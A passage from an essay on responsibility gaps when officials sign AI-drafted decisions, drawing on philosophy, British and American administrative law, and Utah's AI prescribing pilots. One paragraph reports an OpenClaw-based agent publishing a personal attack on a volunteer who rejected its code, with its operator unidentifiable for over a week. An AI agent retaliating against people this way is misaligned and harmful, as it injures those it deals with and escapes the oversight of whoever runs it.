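### The wish to punish someone

Even if nobody deserves punishment, the people harmed may still want to see somebody punished. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, calls this mismatch a retribution gap, as distinct from a liability gap, in which nobody has to pay. A legislature can close a liability gap by requiring manufacturers to compensate victims regardless of fault, but it cannot make a blameless person deserve punishment. Danaher expects people to search eagerly for someone who deserves punishment and find no one, and considers the retribution gap much harder to close than other gaps.

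Some people who want retribution will settle for a target who does not deserve it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, cite Danaher's warning that frustration at finding no one to punish may fuel a desire for a scapegoat. In the accidents Elish describes, blame fell on the nearest human, and the retribution gap offers one reason why people look for a human to blame at all.

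A claimant who loses her income because of an unsigned, automated refusal has nobody obvious to be angry with. If an officer signs the letter, she has a name, and it looks as if the officer considered her case and turned her down. Blaming the officer then satisfies the wish to punish, though the officer does not deserve it. If the responsibility gap is real, the officer absorbs blame that properly belongs to no one, and exposing the officer's managers would not correct the injustice.

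### Which gaps a signature could close

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias and Sparrow described only one of four responsibility gaps. They also deny that learning machines created the problem, since large bureaucracies and companies can produce gaps without any AI. The table lists the four gaps and what the officer's signature could do about each.

| Gap | What is missing | What a signature could do |
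|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame, given what they intended, knew and controlled | Nothing by itself, since signing adds no knowledge |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another, as a doctor explains a diagnosis to a patient | Little, unless the signer understands the decision |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public officials to a public forum | Give the forum somebody to summon, but not the reasons |
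| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfil it | Motivate the signer to take care, if she has the time and authority |

The active responsibility gap is the one a signature is most likely to close. An officer who expects to answer for her refusals may read more carefully, ask for the medical file, or report a strange run of drafts. But with 72 seconds per draft, she can do little of this, and extra care would catch only the errors she is able to recognise.

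The signature could also indirectly help public accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that governments are shifting discretion to software experts, often at private companies, whose work the public finds hard to scrutinise. The officer could direct a tribunal to the company that supplied the forecast, but so could a contact person named on the letter, and that person would not have to be liable for the decision.

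*Responsibility Gaps* objects that the four gaps have different causes and may not belong in one category. For example, software that explained its forecasts might improve public accountability but still leave nobody culpable for a bad forecast. The objection is fair, and it gives agencies another reason not to treat a signature as a remedy for all four.

### Unpredictable does not mean uncontrolled

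Matthias moves too quickly from "nobody could predict this output" to "nobody had control". At 94 per cent accuracy, the agency would issue about 24 wrong refusals a day. Its managers could not say which refusals would be wrong, but they could predict how many and reduce the harm by adding a quick appeal or not using the system. Similarly, a haulage firm that sends drivers out after 20-hour shifts would not be excused because it did not know which of them would crash.

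Matthias anticipated this reply. He says that even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, this does not guarantee against an error, so the statistic does not settle who is responsible. He is right that an individual error remains possible, but people are often responsible for risks they knowingly impose, even though they rarely have guarantees. Sparrow's artillery officer, for example, cannot predict where every shell will land. Sparrow's argument needed a weapon that truly chooses, not just an unpredictable one, and he admitted that what this amounts to "must remain somewhat mysterious". Software that scores benefit claims for a purpose the agency has set seems closer to the artillery than to such a weapon.

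The harder cases are those in which everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway. Treating these as accidents, like the vehicle lost on Mars, can feel wrong. *Responsibility Gaps* reports a condition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that explains why: if a human had done the same thing, that human would have been responsible. An official who ignored a doctor's letter, for example, would be at fault. When software gives the letter too little weight, the claimant loses just as much, even though nobody ignored it. Some gaps may therefore survive, though they are much narrower than Matthias thought.

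On one formal definition, the officer is responsible for every wrong refusal because she could have vetoed it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count a person as responsible for an outcome if she had an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. In their example, Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and was hit by a lorry that could not have stopped in time. The uncle counts as responsible because he could have prevented the collision by driving on, whereas the lorry driver could have done nothing.

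However, the test leaves out knowledge. The uncle would have needed to know what was behind him. The officer can prevent all wrong refusals by signing nothing, but then she also blocks the correct ones, and people with no right to benefits may be paid. She can stop a decision from taking effect, but neither signing nor refusing to sign guarantees that each claim is decided correctly, so her veto gives her very little control over whether decisions are right.

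Approval rules can also create a gap without AI. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board votes first and says no, and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might still have refused. The governor could not overrule the board. Neither is responsible by Jiang and Naumov's definition. A benefits agency would create the same gap if stopping a refusal required two officers to agree. It could avoid the gap by letting either officer stop a refusal alone.

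### An impossibility theorem

A recent theorem appears to put the gap beyond dispute. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, model groups of people and AI agents that act together, and divide responsibility for each type of outcome among the members, including the artificial ones. They require four things of any acceptable division:

1. Attributability: only members who made a causal difference to the outcome bear responsibility for it.
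2. Foreseeability bound: no member's share exceeds the probability with which that member could have foreseen the outcome.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one member's share reaches some minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes both people and AI, such as a doctor whose corrections go back into the system that advises her. Each AI agent has an autonomy score between 0 and 1, the product of how far it acts outside human approval and how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. The lowest score in the loop is *a*. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the loop's members, and that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). When *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, this total is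 less than 1, and no division meets all the requirements.

In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. With an autonomy score of 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so the three together bear at most 0.9 and nobody bears the remaining tenth. The paper's example hospital is far below the threshold, at 0.175, and its group of trading systems is just below it, at 0.621. These scores are invented, and the paper's 3,000 simulated groups test whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real organisations.

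The proof does not use non-vacuity. It relies mainly on the foreseeability bound, which is hard to accept. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder and fires at someone, who dies. He could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so the bound limits his share of responsibility to a sixth, and completeness requires somebody else to bear the rest. Nearly everyone would hold him fully responsible because he chose to take the risk. The requirements conflict here without any AI or feedback loop. The bound assumes that a person who could not predict a result is to that extent not responsible for it, which is the inference in dispute.

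Most signers fall outside the theorem. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's example, officials review all AI output before acting and send nothing back within the same round of decisions. There is no loop, so the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the AI is, but the officials may still not understand what they approve. The paper's remark about named overseers is more relevant to a signature. An organisation can always make the shares add up by assigning responsibility to one person, but if she had no influence on the outcome, the assignment violates both attributability and the foreseeability bound. The impossibility also disappears if attributability requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, which Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest some relational traditions of ethics would allow.

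### What practitioners say

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals (13 technical, 7 legal and 7 working on AI's social side) and combined them with 15 academic papers. They sorted the conditions under which nobody can be held to account into 9 categories and 20 themes. The conditions include responsibility spread across suppliers, systems that outpace human oversight, and people who build AI without knowing which standards apply to them.

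One theme, "nominal responsibility", describes a person who is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. It fits many signers, but the benefits officer has the formal authority and lacks the time or competence to use it well. The evidence is thin, with three coded passages from the interviews and three from the literature. The researchers collected the interviews for a broader project, so they did not design the questions to find such cases.

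The paper's title overstates its findings. Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a scale, and accountability is conceptually impossible only at the far end, because the AI system itself cannot experience punishment or remorse. New rules or incentives could change most of the other conditions, though this might be politically difficult. One interviewee compared AI to a dog that bites someone: "You are going to sue the person who owns the dog." This comparison supports looking for a responsible human rather than concluding that there is none.

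The study also examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an agent running on OpenClaw published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, and for more than a week nobody could identify its operator. The agent had acted far more independently than a system that drafts letters for approval. Even so, there was an operator to hold responsible, and the immediate difficulty was finding that person.

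### Living with the gap

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but are not troubled by them. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, counts Peter Königs among them. Danaher worries that unpunished harms will erode trust in the law. Königs replies that sanctions can serve purposes other than retribution, such as preventing future harm, and that such sanctions may satisfy the public's desire for justice. Gogoshin goes further and argues that AI neither creates a new problem nor makes the old one significantly worse, because the practice of blaming people was already badly flawed. On this view, the important aims are to encourage responsible behaviour and reduce harm, and societies can pursue both without finding anyone who deserves to suffer.

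In a 2022 article, Danaher himself came to see some benefit in responsibility gaps. The benefit is clearest when every option wrongs somebody. If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it, leaving the choice to a machine might spare a doctor the blame for a decision with no right answer. Requiring her to sign the machine's choice would remove that benefit.

These arguments make it easier to accept that no one can be blamed than that no one can explain the decision. Perhaps nobody needs to suffer for a wrong refusal, and an agency that accepted this might stop asking its officers to sign what they cannot review. But the claimant wanted to know why her money stopped, and Königs doesn't say in his reply whom she should ask. Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap and argue that too many people are responsible.

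## The view that the signer answers for the choice to rely

The benefits officer cannot tell a tribunal why the forecast went against a claimant, but she did decide to sign the output of a system she had not checked. On a third view of the signer, she has to account for that decision. The tribunal should ask her why she trusted the system, what she knew about its record and what would have made her stop relying on it. She can answer these questions, well or badly, without understanding any of the forecasts.

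Governments have long run on a similar idea, because ministers sign for far more than they can read.

### Ministers and their officials

In 1942 an official in Britain's Ministry of Works requisitioned a food factory, using a wartime power that legally belonged to the Commissioners of Works. The factory's owner, Carltona, argued in court, among other things, that the Commissioners had never considered the matter themselves.

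Lord Greene rejected this argument in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Ministers have too many powers to exercise them all in person, so officials normally exercise them "under the authority of the ministers", as quoted in Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment*. In law, the official's decision counts as the minister's. Lord Greene added that a minister who gave an important matter to an official too junior to handle it competently would have to answer to Parliament for choosing that official.

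The doctrine also covers technical matters. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Interactive key cases* includes a case in which a minister was allowed to leave a decision about breathalysing equipment to an official, and so did not need to know how a breathalyser worked.

Requiring ministers to approve everything would not have helped. In February 1954 an MP asked Winston Churchill to ensure that no message conveying government policy went to a foreign power without a minister's express approval. Churchill replied that "such a rigid rule would not be practicable", according to Hansard (1954), the official record of Parliament. The rule might have put ministers in the benefits officer's position, approving messages faster than they could read them.

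Some decisions are too serious to delegate. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed two convictions of Gerry Adams, the former president of Sinn Féin, for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. A junior minister had signed the detention order, and the court held that the law required the Secretary of State to consider it personally. Landmark Chambers asked whether the judgment had rewritten the Carltona doctrine. At the least, the judgment means that signers who defend their choice to rely on someone else must first show that the law allowed it.

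### Crichel Down and the duty to explain

Before the Second World War, the Air Ministry compulsorily bought farmland at Crichel Down in Dorset for bombing practice. Agriculture officials later arranged to keep the land in public ownership and let it to a tenant, although a family that had owned part of it wanted it back. A public inquiry in 1954 strongly criticised the officials. The minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned even though the inquiry, according to The Spectator's *At Westminster*, had excused him from any responsibility for the "muddles and evasions".

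In the debate that followed, the Home Secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, said that a minister must protect an official who carried out an explicit order or properly followed the minister's policy (Hansard, 1954). If an official makes a minor mistake, the minister accepts responsibility for it, promises to correct it and does not expose the official to public criticism. A minister need not defend reprehensible conduct that he disapproves of and knew nothing about, but he still "remains constitutionally responsible" for the fact that something has gone wrong, and must tell Parliament what happened and "render an account of his stewardship".

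Maxwell Fyfe distinguished explaining a failure from being to blame for it. A minister who knew nothing about a wrongful act can hardly justify it, but can still explain how the department came to do it, what instructions the officials had and what will change.

He also answered the objection that government had grown too large for any minister to follow. Ministers can issue standing instructions, he said, and set rules to ensure that matters "of importance, of difficulty or of political danger" reach them. A signer could set similar rules. The officer has time to review 12 of her 400 drafts properly, and she could have the ones in which a doctor's letter contradicts the forecast sent to her. A tribunal could then question her about the rule, which she understands, even if it could not usefully question her about the forecast.

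But a minister can also question the officials who acted, as Dugdale did at Crichel Down before deciding what to do about them. The officer has nobody below her to ask, so she can describe how well the system performs but may never learn why it failed a particular claimant.

### "Accountable but not responsible"

The distinction between explaining and taking the blame is convenient for ministers in trouble. In the 1990s Sir Robin Butler, the head of the British civil service, defended a version of it, arguing that ministers are always accountable to Parliament for their departments but responsible, in the sense of deserving blame, only for what they were personally involved in. Critics summarised this as "accountable but not responsible".

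A dispute over prisons showed how ministers could use the distinction between taking blame and giving an account. After escapes from two high-security prisons, Home Secretary Michael Howard dismissed the director general of the Prison Service, Derek Lewis, in 1995 and kept his own job. Howard said that he was responsible for policy and Lewis for operations. Lewis objected that Howard had constantly interfered in operations. A parliamentary committee concluded in 1996 that nobody could draw a sharp line between what a minister is to blame for and what he only has to explain. In 1997, an MP asked John Major how far the Crichel Down precedent still applied to resignations, and Major referred the MP to a government memorandum (Hansard, 1997).

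The distinction is sound, and *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* argues that an organisation's rules for making its members accountable can bring moral benefits that praise and blame alone cannot. Howard's defence was suspect because he also had a large say in where policy ended and operations began. Managers at the benefits agency could do the same by claiming the quota and the software as policy and leaving the officers to answer for every wrong refusal as operations.

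When a minister gives the account, the people who know most can also remain hidden. In January 1943 an MP complained that the Home Office was withholding the name of an official accused of wrongdoing. Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, replied that it was the minister who was responsible to Parliament (Hansard 1943).

Courts have sometimes separated the office from the person holding it. Home Secretary Kenneth Baker, acting on legal advice, failed to obey a judge's order to bring back an asylum seeker whom officials had removed. In *M v Home Office* (1993), the House of Lords upheld a finding of contempt, but against the office of Home Secretary rather than Baker personally. An agency could likewise answer for a wrong refusal as an institution, even if the officer who signed it was not personally at fault.

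### "The one who decides must hear"

American law has a famous statement of the opposite principle. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture capped the rates charged by the agencies that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner took extensive testimony, and the Secretary signed the order. The agencies alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and knew about the case only from talking to his employees.

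In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that whoever made the decision had to consider and appraise the evidence personally. The Secretary of Agriculture did not have to sit through the testimony, because an examiner could collect the evidence and competent subordinates could analyse it. The Court also held that the Secretary's description of his procedure in the order did not settle whether he had met this requirement. Likewise, a statement above the officer's signature that she had carefully considered the claim would not settle whether she had.

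On this principle, the officer could not defend herself by showing that the system was reliable. The livestock agencies had a right to a hearing, and a decision by someone who had not considered the evidence denied them one, however good the advice from the Secretary's employees was.

*Carltona* and *Morgan* can be reconciled because the statute in *Morgan* required a full hearing, whereas the wartime regulations in *Carltona* did not. The argument for relying on someone else's judgment weakens as a decision comes to resemble a judgment on one person's evidence. A benefits agency might therefore let officers rely on software for initial decisions but not let the tribunal do so on appeal.

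The principle was hard to enforce. By the time the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1938, the Secretary had testified that he had dipped into the bulky record and read the agencies' briefs. The Court struck down the order for a different reason. The agencies had had no fair chance to answer the government's proposed findings. In a further appeal in 1941, the Court disapproved of questioning the Secretary at all about how he had reached his decision. Officials still had a duty to consider the evidence, but litigants could rarely find out whether they had done so.

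### Responsibility for deploying a system

Philosophers have replied to the responsibility gap by pointing to the choice to rely. Himmelreich (2019) points out that the argument for a gap assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm, and he rejects that assumption. If a commander can either deploy a weapon or leave it behind, and only deploying it risks harm, she has some control over the harm even if the weapon selects its own targets. Himmelreich hopes to support the more general idea that superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

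The argument fits the agency's managers better than the officer, since the managers decided whether to use the software. It also addresses only the control condition for responsibility, not the knowledge condition, which is harder for the officer to meet. A commander who deployed a weapon whose maker had hidden its defects would have the same choice but much less to answer for.

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. After a wrong refusal, for example, people could ask the officer, her managers and the developers for explanations and expect them to change what they do. This is a good reason to keep asking questions when nobody obviously deserves blame, but it helps less in deciding whether the officer had adequate grounds for signing a particular draft.

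Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a more definite test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their "tracing" condition builds on a familiar thought about drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of a crash, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink beforehand. Similarly, it should be possible to trace what an automated system does back to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must be in a position to understand:

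- what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
- that other people may legitimately blame her, or react to her in other moral ways, because of those effects.

Tracing requires knowledge of the system in general, so a signer might satisfy the condition without being able to review any single output. But one person must have both kinds of understanding. The officer knows that claimants will be angry with her but may know little about how the system behaves, while an engineer may know how it behaves and never imagine that a claimant could hold him responsible. If the agency trained its officers in the system's known weaknesses, at least some of them could satisfy the condition.

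### Prescriptions in Utah

A signer who does not understand how a system works can still know how often it has been right. Utah regulators are allowing Nolla Health to reduce human review as its app builds a record. The app assesses photographs of a patient's face and prescribes creams and gels to adults with mild to moderate acne. The pilot began on 5 October 2026 and runs for a year.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Authorized AI Pilots*, two licensed physicians review every prescription in the first stage before the company sends it. Lund's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026) reports that this stage covers the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers up to 500, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. The state requires a sample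 of at least 10 per cent a month, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample. It also describes one physician reviewing prescriptions in the first stage, rather than two.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that every prescription goes out under a physician's licence, so a physician remains the official prescriber throughout. It adds that in the office's other pilots, the physician may approve each refill directly or through a protocol set for the system. Once the first stage ends, a pharmacy can therefore receive a prescription in the name of a physician who has never seen it. If the prescription harms the patient, the physician can explain only why she trusted the system.

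### What a track record lets a signer say

Suppose that reviewers check *n* prescriptions and find no errors. If the system's true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty. The table shows what this would mean for the benefits officer if reviewers had checked her system's drafts the same way.

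| Cases checked with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong refusals a day at that rate, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 12 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 4.8 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.2 |

After reviewers have found no errors in 500 cases, a signer can tell a forum what they checked, how many errors they could have missed by bad luck, and why she thought the remaining risk acceptable. The forum can challenge each part of that account. It might accept an error rate of 0.6 per cent for acne cream but reject it for refusals that leave people without an income.

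The officer could collect the evidence herself. If she drew 12 of her 400 drafts at random each day and reviewed them properly, she would check 500 in 42 working days. If the system was right only 94 per cent of the time, she would have a 52 per cent chance of finding an error on the first day and a 98 per cent chance by the end of the first week. But she would have signed nearly 17,000 drafts by the time she had checked 500, so the agency ought to do the checking before it relies on the system.

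The figures in the table hold only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the upper bound after 100 clean cases doubles to about 6 per cent. According to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Nolla can also advance without a clean run, if its system agrees with the physicians in 95 per cent of cases and never misses a condition that should have stopped it. Nolla could therefore advance with five disagreements in 100 cases, and if the system were wrong in all five, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 10 per cent.

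Neither agreement nor disagreement shows whether the system was right. In early data from another Utah pilot, in which Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring if the clinicians are usually right, but the system could also have learned their bad habits, in which case they would approve its mistakes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the first results came from a small sample reviewed by the company's own physicians. The state has begun an independent review.

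New cases also have to resemble the old ones. Utah makes this more likely by limiting Nolla to a few treatments and excluding severe acne and pregnant patients. In the Doctronic pilot, the original agreement allowed the system to move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, so a drug might have reached that stage after only a handful of renewals. The state corrected this by amending the agreement to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medications. A software update raises the same problem, because part of the record then comes from a version no longer in use.

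An error rate gives trivial and terrible errors the same weight. A system that made a dangerous mistake once in 2,000 cases would have a 78 per cent chance of making none in the first 500. A signer who relies on a clean record should therefore be able to explain what would happen after such a mistake. In its prescribing pilots for new treatments, Utah requires companies to pause and return to full physician review after a severe adverse event.

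### Who judges the decision to rely

The Doctronic pilot led to a dispute about who should decide that relying on a system is safe. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the pilot only once the system was live, and recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It argued that renewing a prescription requires a clinician to reassess the patient each time. Officials refused to suspend it, because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

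That reply defended the first phase, in which nobody yet had to rely on the system alone, but did not answer the board's objection to the later phases. Officials did say that other medical professionals had examined the plan, and they invited the board to review the data. In October 2026, the state's public record still listed the pilot as being in its first phase.

Utah has also promised that its professional licensing division will not take enforcement action for unlicensed or unprofessional conduct over prescriptions that Nolla's system issues under the agreed protocol. The promise extends to physicians who rely on the system. Patients can still sue, and the company must carry insurance. But malpractice courts usually become involved only after someone has been harmed, whereas a licensing body could ask a physician whether she should have trusted the system at all. The state's AI office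 and its auditors can question the company, but this is not quite the same as asking the physician about her decision to rely on the system.

A pharmacy expert quoted in Drug Topics (2026) said that Doctronic had accepted that both the company and its physicians were liable for problems its system caused. Accepting liability settles who might pay, but it does not show that anyone has good reasons to rely on the system.

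### When the signer had no choice

The physicians in Utah can presumably decide whether to work for a company that uses their names this way. The benefits officer's managers chose her agency's software, so they are the ones a tribunal should ask why the agency bought it, which trials they saw and what alternatives they rejected. The officer can account only for her own part, such as continuing to sign after noticing a strange run of refusals.

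She answers for even less if she may not refuse to sign. She could truthfully tell the tribunal that she relied on the system because her manager ordered her to, and the tribunal could easily verify this, but it would explain her manager's choice rather than her own. Under Maxwell Fyfe's rule, the person who gave an explicit order must protect the person who carried it out, which seems right here. The rule does not excuse everything, and an officer who sees that the system is rejecting every claim from one hospital should still report it. If she does and her manager tells her to keep signing, the manager has to account for what follows.

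A signer may also be unable to judge the system's record. An officer who knows no statistics might not realise that the first 12 drafts on a Monday are a worse sample than 12 drawn at random. She could ask an auditor, but then she would have to explain why she trusted the auditor. This regress can end because the questions become easier. Judging whether an auditor is qualified and independent takes less expertise than judging a sample, which takes less than judging a medical forecast. Similarly, Lord Greene's minister could recognise an experienced official without sharing the official's expertise.

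For some decisions, though, there is no record of the system's accuracy. Suppose the system refuses a claim because it predicts that the claimant will be fit for work within six months. If she takes a job, the prediction looks correct, but she may have taken it despite being in pain, because the money stopped. If she doesn't appeal, the agency may never hear from her again. An officer could sign thousands of such refusals and learn almost nothing about how many were wrong. The officer would then be relying on the system without adequate grounds, and an honest account of that reliance would give a reason to stop using it.

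On this view, even where the record is good, the officer's 400 signatures add nothing to her account, because her reasons for relying on the system are the same for every draft. One manager could instead sign a single document setting out when and why the agency relies on the system, and answer for that. This would be more honest than asking officers to sign letters they have not read, and the tribunal could question someone who had a choice about relying on the system.

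Suppose the record is long, independent auditors have checked it, and the manager's reasons for relying on the system satisfy the tribunal. At an error rate of 0.6 per cent, the agency would still wrongly refuse two or three people a day. When one of them appeals, the manager can show that relying on the system was reasonable, and on this view has nothing more to answer for. The claimant, who has gone months without income because of a decision the agency made in its own name, may reasonably think somebody still owes her an answer.

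## The view that one can owe an answer without being at fault

On a fourth view of the signer, the wrongly refused claimant is right to think somebody owes her an answer, because people can owe an answer for a harm that was not their fault. One argument for this view starts from a bolder proposal, that a person agree in advance to take the blame.

### A blank cheque for blame

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's point that when an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who are surrendering, neither its programmer nor the weapon itself can fairly take the blame. They propose a "blank check", in which a president or general agrees, before anyone deploys such weapons, to accept the blame, and any praise, for whatever the weapons do. She must agree to this to hold the office, and she enjoys its prestige in return. Champagne and Tonkens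 do not endorse the weapons, but they think the agreement would answer Sparrow's objection to them.

They openly compare their proposal with scapegoating. Only the commander's agreement needs to connect her with the killing, just as only a convention connects the word "chair" with chairs. But a scapegoat has no say, whereas the commander consents, like a ship's captain who accepts blame for her officers' conduct as part of the job. They also expect the agreement to discourage recklessness, because a commander who could go to prison for harm a weapon unlawfully causes has good reason to prevent it. They conclude that if nobody will sign, nobody should deploy the weapon.

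The benefits officer's signature has few of these advantages. She cannot stop the agency from using its software, so her reluctance would not discourage its use, and her job carries little prestige. Champagne and Tonkens also say that someone forced to sign is not liable, and the blame arguably passes to whoever forced her. An officer who would lose her job by refusing has more freedom than someone signing at gunpoint, but much less than a president. The agency's chief executive would be a better candidate for a blank cheque.

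### Why consent cannot create blame

Maximilian Kiener, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, objects that consent would not be enough even for a president. If the commander is not at fault for the killing, blame is out of place, whatever she agreed to beforehand. If she is at fault, perhaps because she skipped the tests, blame is appropriate whether or not she agreed. The blank cheque therefore cannot justify blame in exactly the cases for which Champagne and Tonkens designed it, since a responsibility gap opens only when nobody is at fault.

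The dilemma depends on a close connection between blame and fault, which Kiener defends under each of the main theories of blame. If blame is a negative moral judgement, there must be a failing to judge. If it is an emotion such as resentment, it does not fit a person who has done nothing to resent. If it is a change in a relationship, such as no longer counting someone as a friend, it needs a reason of the right kind. A person also cannot make hatred of herself fitting just by declaring that she deserves it. By fault, Kiener means doing something harmful or wrong, or failing to do something required, without a justification or an excuse, so a commander who took a justified risk that turned out badly is not at fault. Kiener extends the argument to criminal punishment, because a conviction condemns the offender as well as burdening her.

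Consent makes the burden fairer only if the commander was free to refuse it. But the freer she is to refuse, the less certain it is that somebody will always agree to take responsibility, as closing the gap requires.

Kiener's dilemma seems right, and it explains why paying the benefits officer to take the blame would not put her at fault. She could, however, agree to the more modest task of explaining herself to the people her signature harms.

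### Taking on a duty to answer

Kiener thinks people can make themselves answerable by declaring that they are, much as they take on obligations by promising. A promise gives the recipient some control, because she can insist on it or release the promiser. Someone who has suffered harm has a similar interest in being owed an explanation that she can demand or forgo. A kind stranger might explain everything to her, but he wouldn't owe her an explanation and could stop whenever he liked.

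Only people who took part in developing or using the system can take on this duty. Claimants might reasonably feel insulted by an apology from a hired actor, or suspect the agency of diverting attention from somebody else. Kiener thinks the gesture is worth most from people who were close to the harm and played an important part in it. The benefits officer was close to the refusal but contributed little to it, while the manager who chose the software and set the quota was further away but contributed much more. On these criteria, a claimant might want to hear from both.

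This commitment, unlike a blank cheque, can be made after the harm. An organisation can also make it a condition of a job, because having to answer is a much lighter burden than accepting punishment when one is not at fault. An agency could therefore fairly ask a signer to meet the people whose claims go wrong, provided it gave her the time and information to say something useful.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener says the strongest objection to this idea is that people do not become responsible by saying that they are. Kiener replies that the responsibility existed all along.

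### The lorry driver

Kiener also takes answerability to be about reasons, so an eyewitness who merely reports what happened is not answering in this sense. Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm whenever two conditions hold:

- **Causation:** she caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
- **Obligation:** she already had a duty to guard against harm of that type.

Neither condition requires fault, so a person can meet both even after doing everything she had a duty to do. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability and credits Duff with the idea that answerability can be strict.

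The standard example is the philosopher Bernard Williams's lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Williams was interested in the peculiar regret the driver would feel, while Kiener is interested in what he owes the parents. The driver has to answer for the death because he caused it and, like everyone who drives, had a duty to guard against collisions. His answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed", with the assurance that the failure was beyond his control. Sometimes an acknowledgement or an apology is enough. Even if the parents already know that he was driving carefully, he owes it to them to say so himself.

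Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) presents the case as a paradox of three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true, and offers strict answerability as the solution. Kiener's later book, *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025), also draws on reverse burdens of proof in criminal law, which require defendants to prove certain points. The lorry driver, like the driver in Duff's example of the damaged car, escapes blame if he can show that he took care, whereas under strict liability such evidence makes no difference.

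### Reasons that do not evaporate

Most philosophers do not recognise this kind of responsibility, so Kiener needs an argument for it. He starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that when people fail to do what they had reason to do, the reason "does not evaporate" but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, but could not, now has reason to take them tomorrow, to make it up to them in some other way, or at least to apologise.

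The lorry driver is a harder case, because he did everything his duty required. Kiener points instead to the mismatch between what the driver's precautions were for and what happened, and asks what the next best thing would be for him to do. It cannot be to dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him, because that would be disrespectful and would add to the harm the parents have suffered. By answering, the driver acknowledges that the accident has given them a claim on him.

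Kiener offers this as the best explanation of the case, not as a proof. A rival explanation is that common decency requires the driver to speak to the parents even though he is not responsible for the death, since a passenger in the lorry who shrugged and walked away would also seem callous. But the parents could ask the driver how fast he was going and when he last had his brakes checked, and he would wrong them by refusing to say. Decency alone does not obviously give them a right to those answers, so Kiener's explanation seems better.

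Shoemaker rejects this view. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. The driver does not endorse any reason for hitting the child, and he has no reason to decide differently in future. Shoemaker also argues that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against one's conduct, which the driver did not have at the time of the accident. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, adopt Kiener's reply that the opportunity came earlier. When the driver had his brakes checked, he was already responding to the reasons against running people over. If that reply works, a signer who cannot recognise a bad decision may still be answerable for it, as long as she had a chance to take precautions beforehand.

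### Too many people who owe an answer

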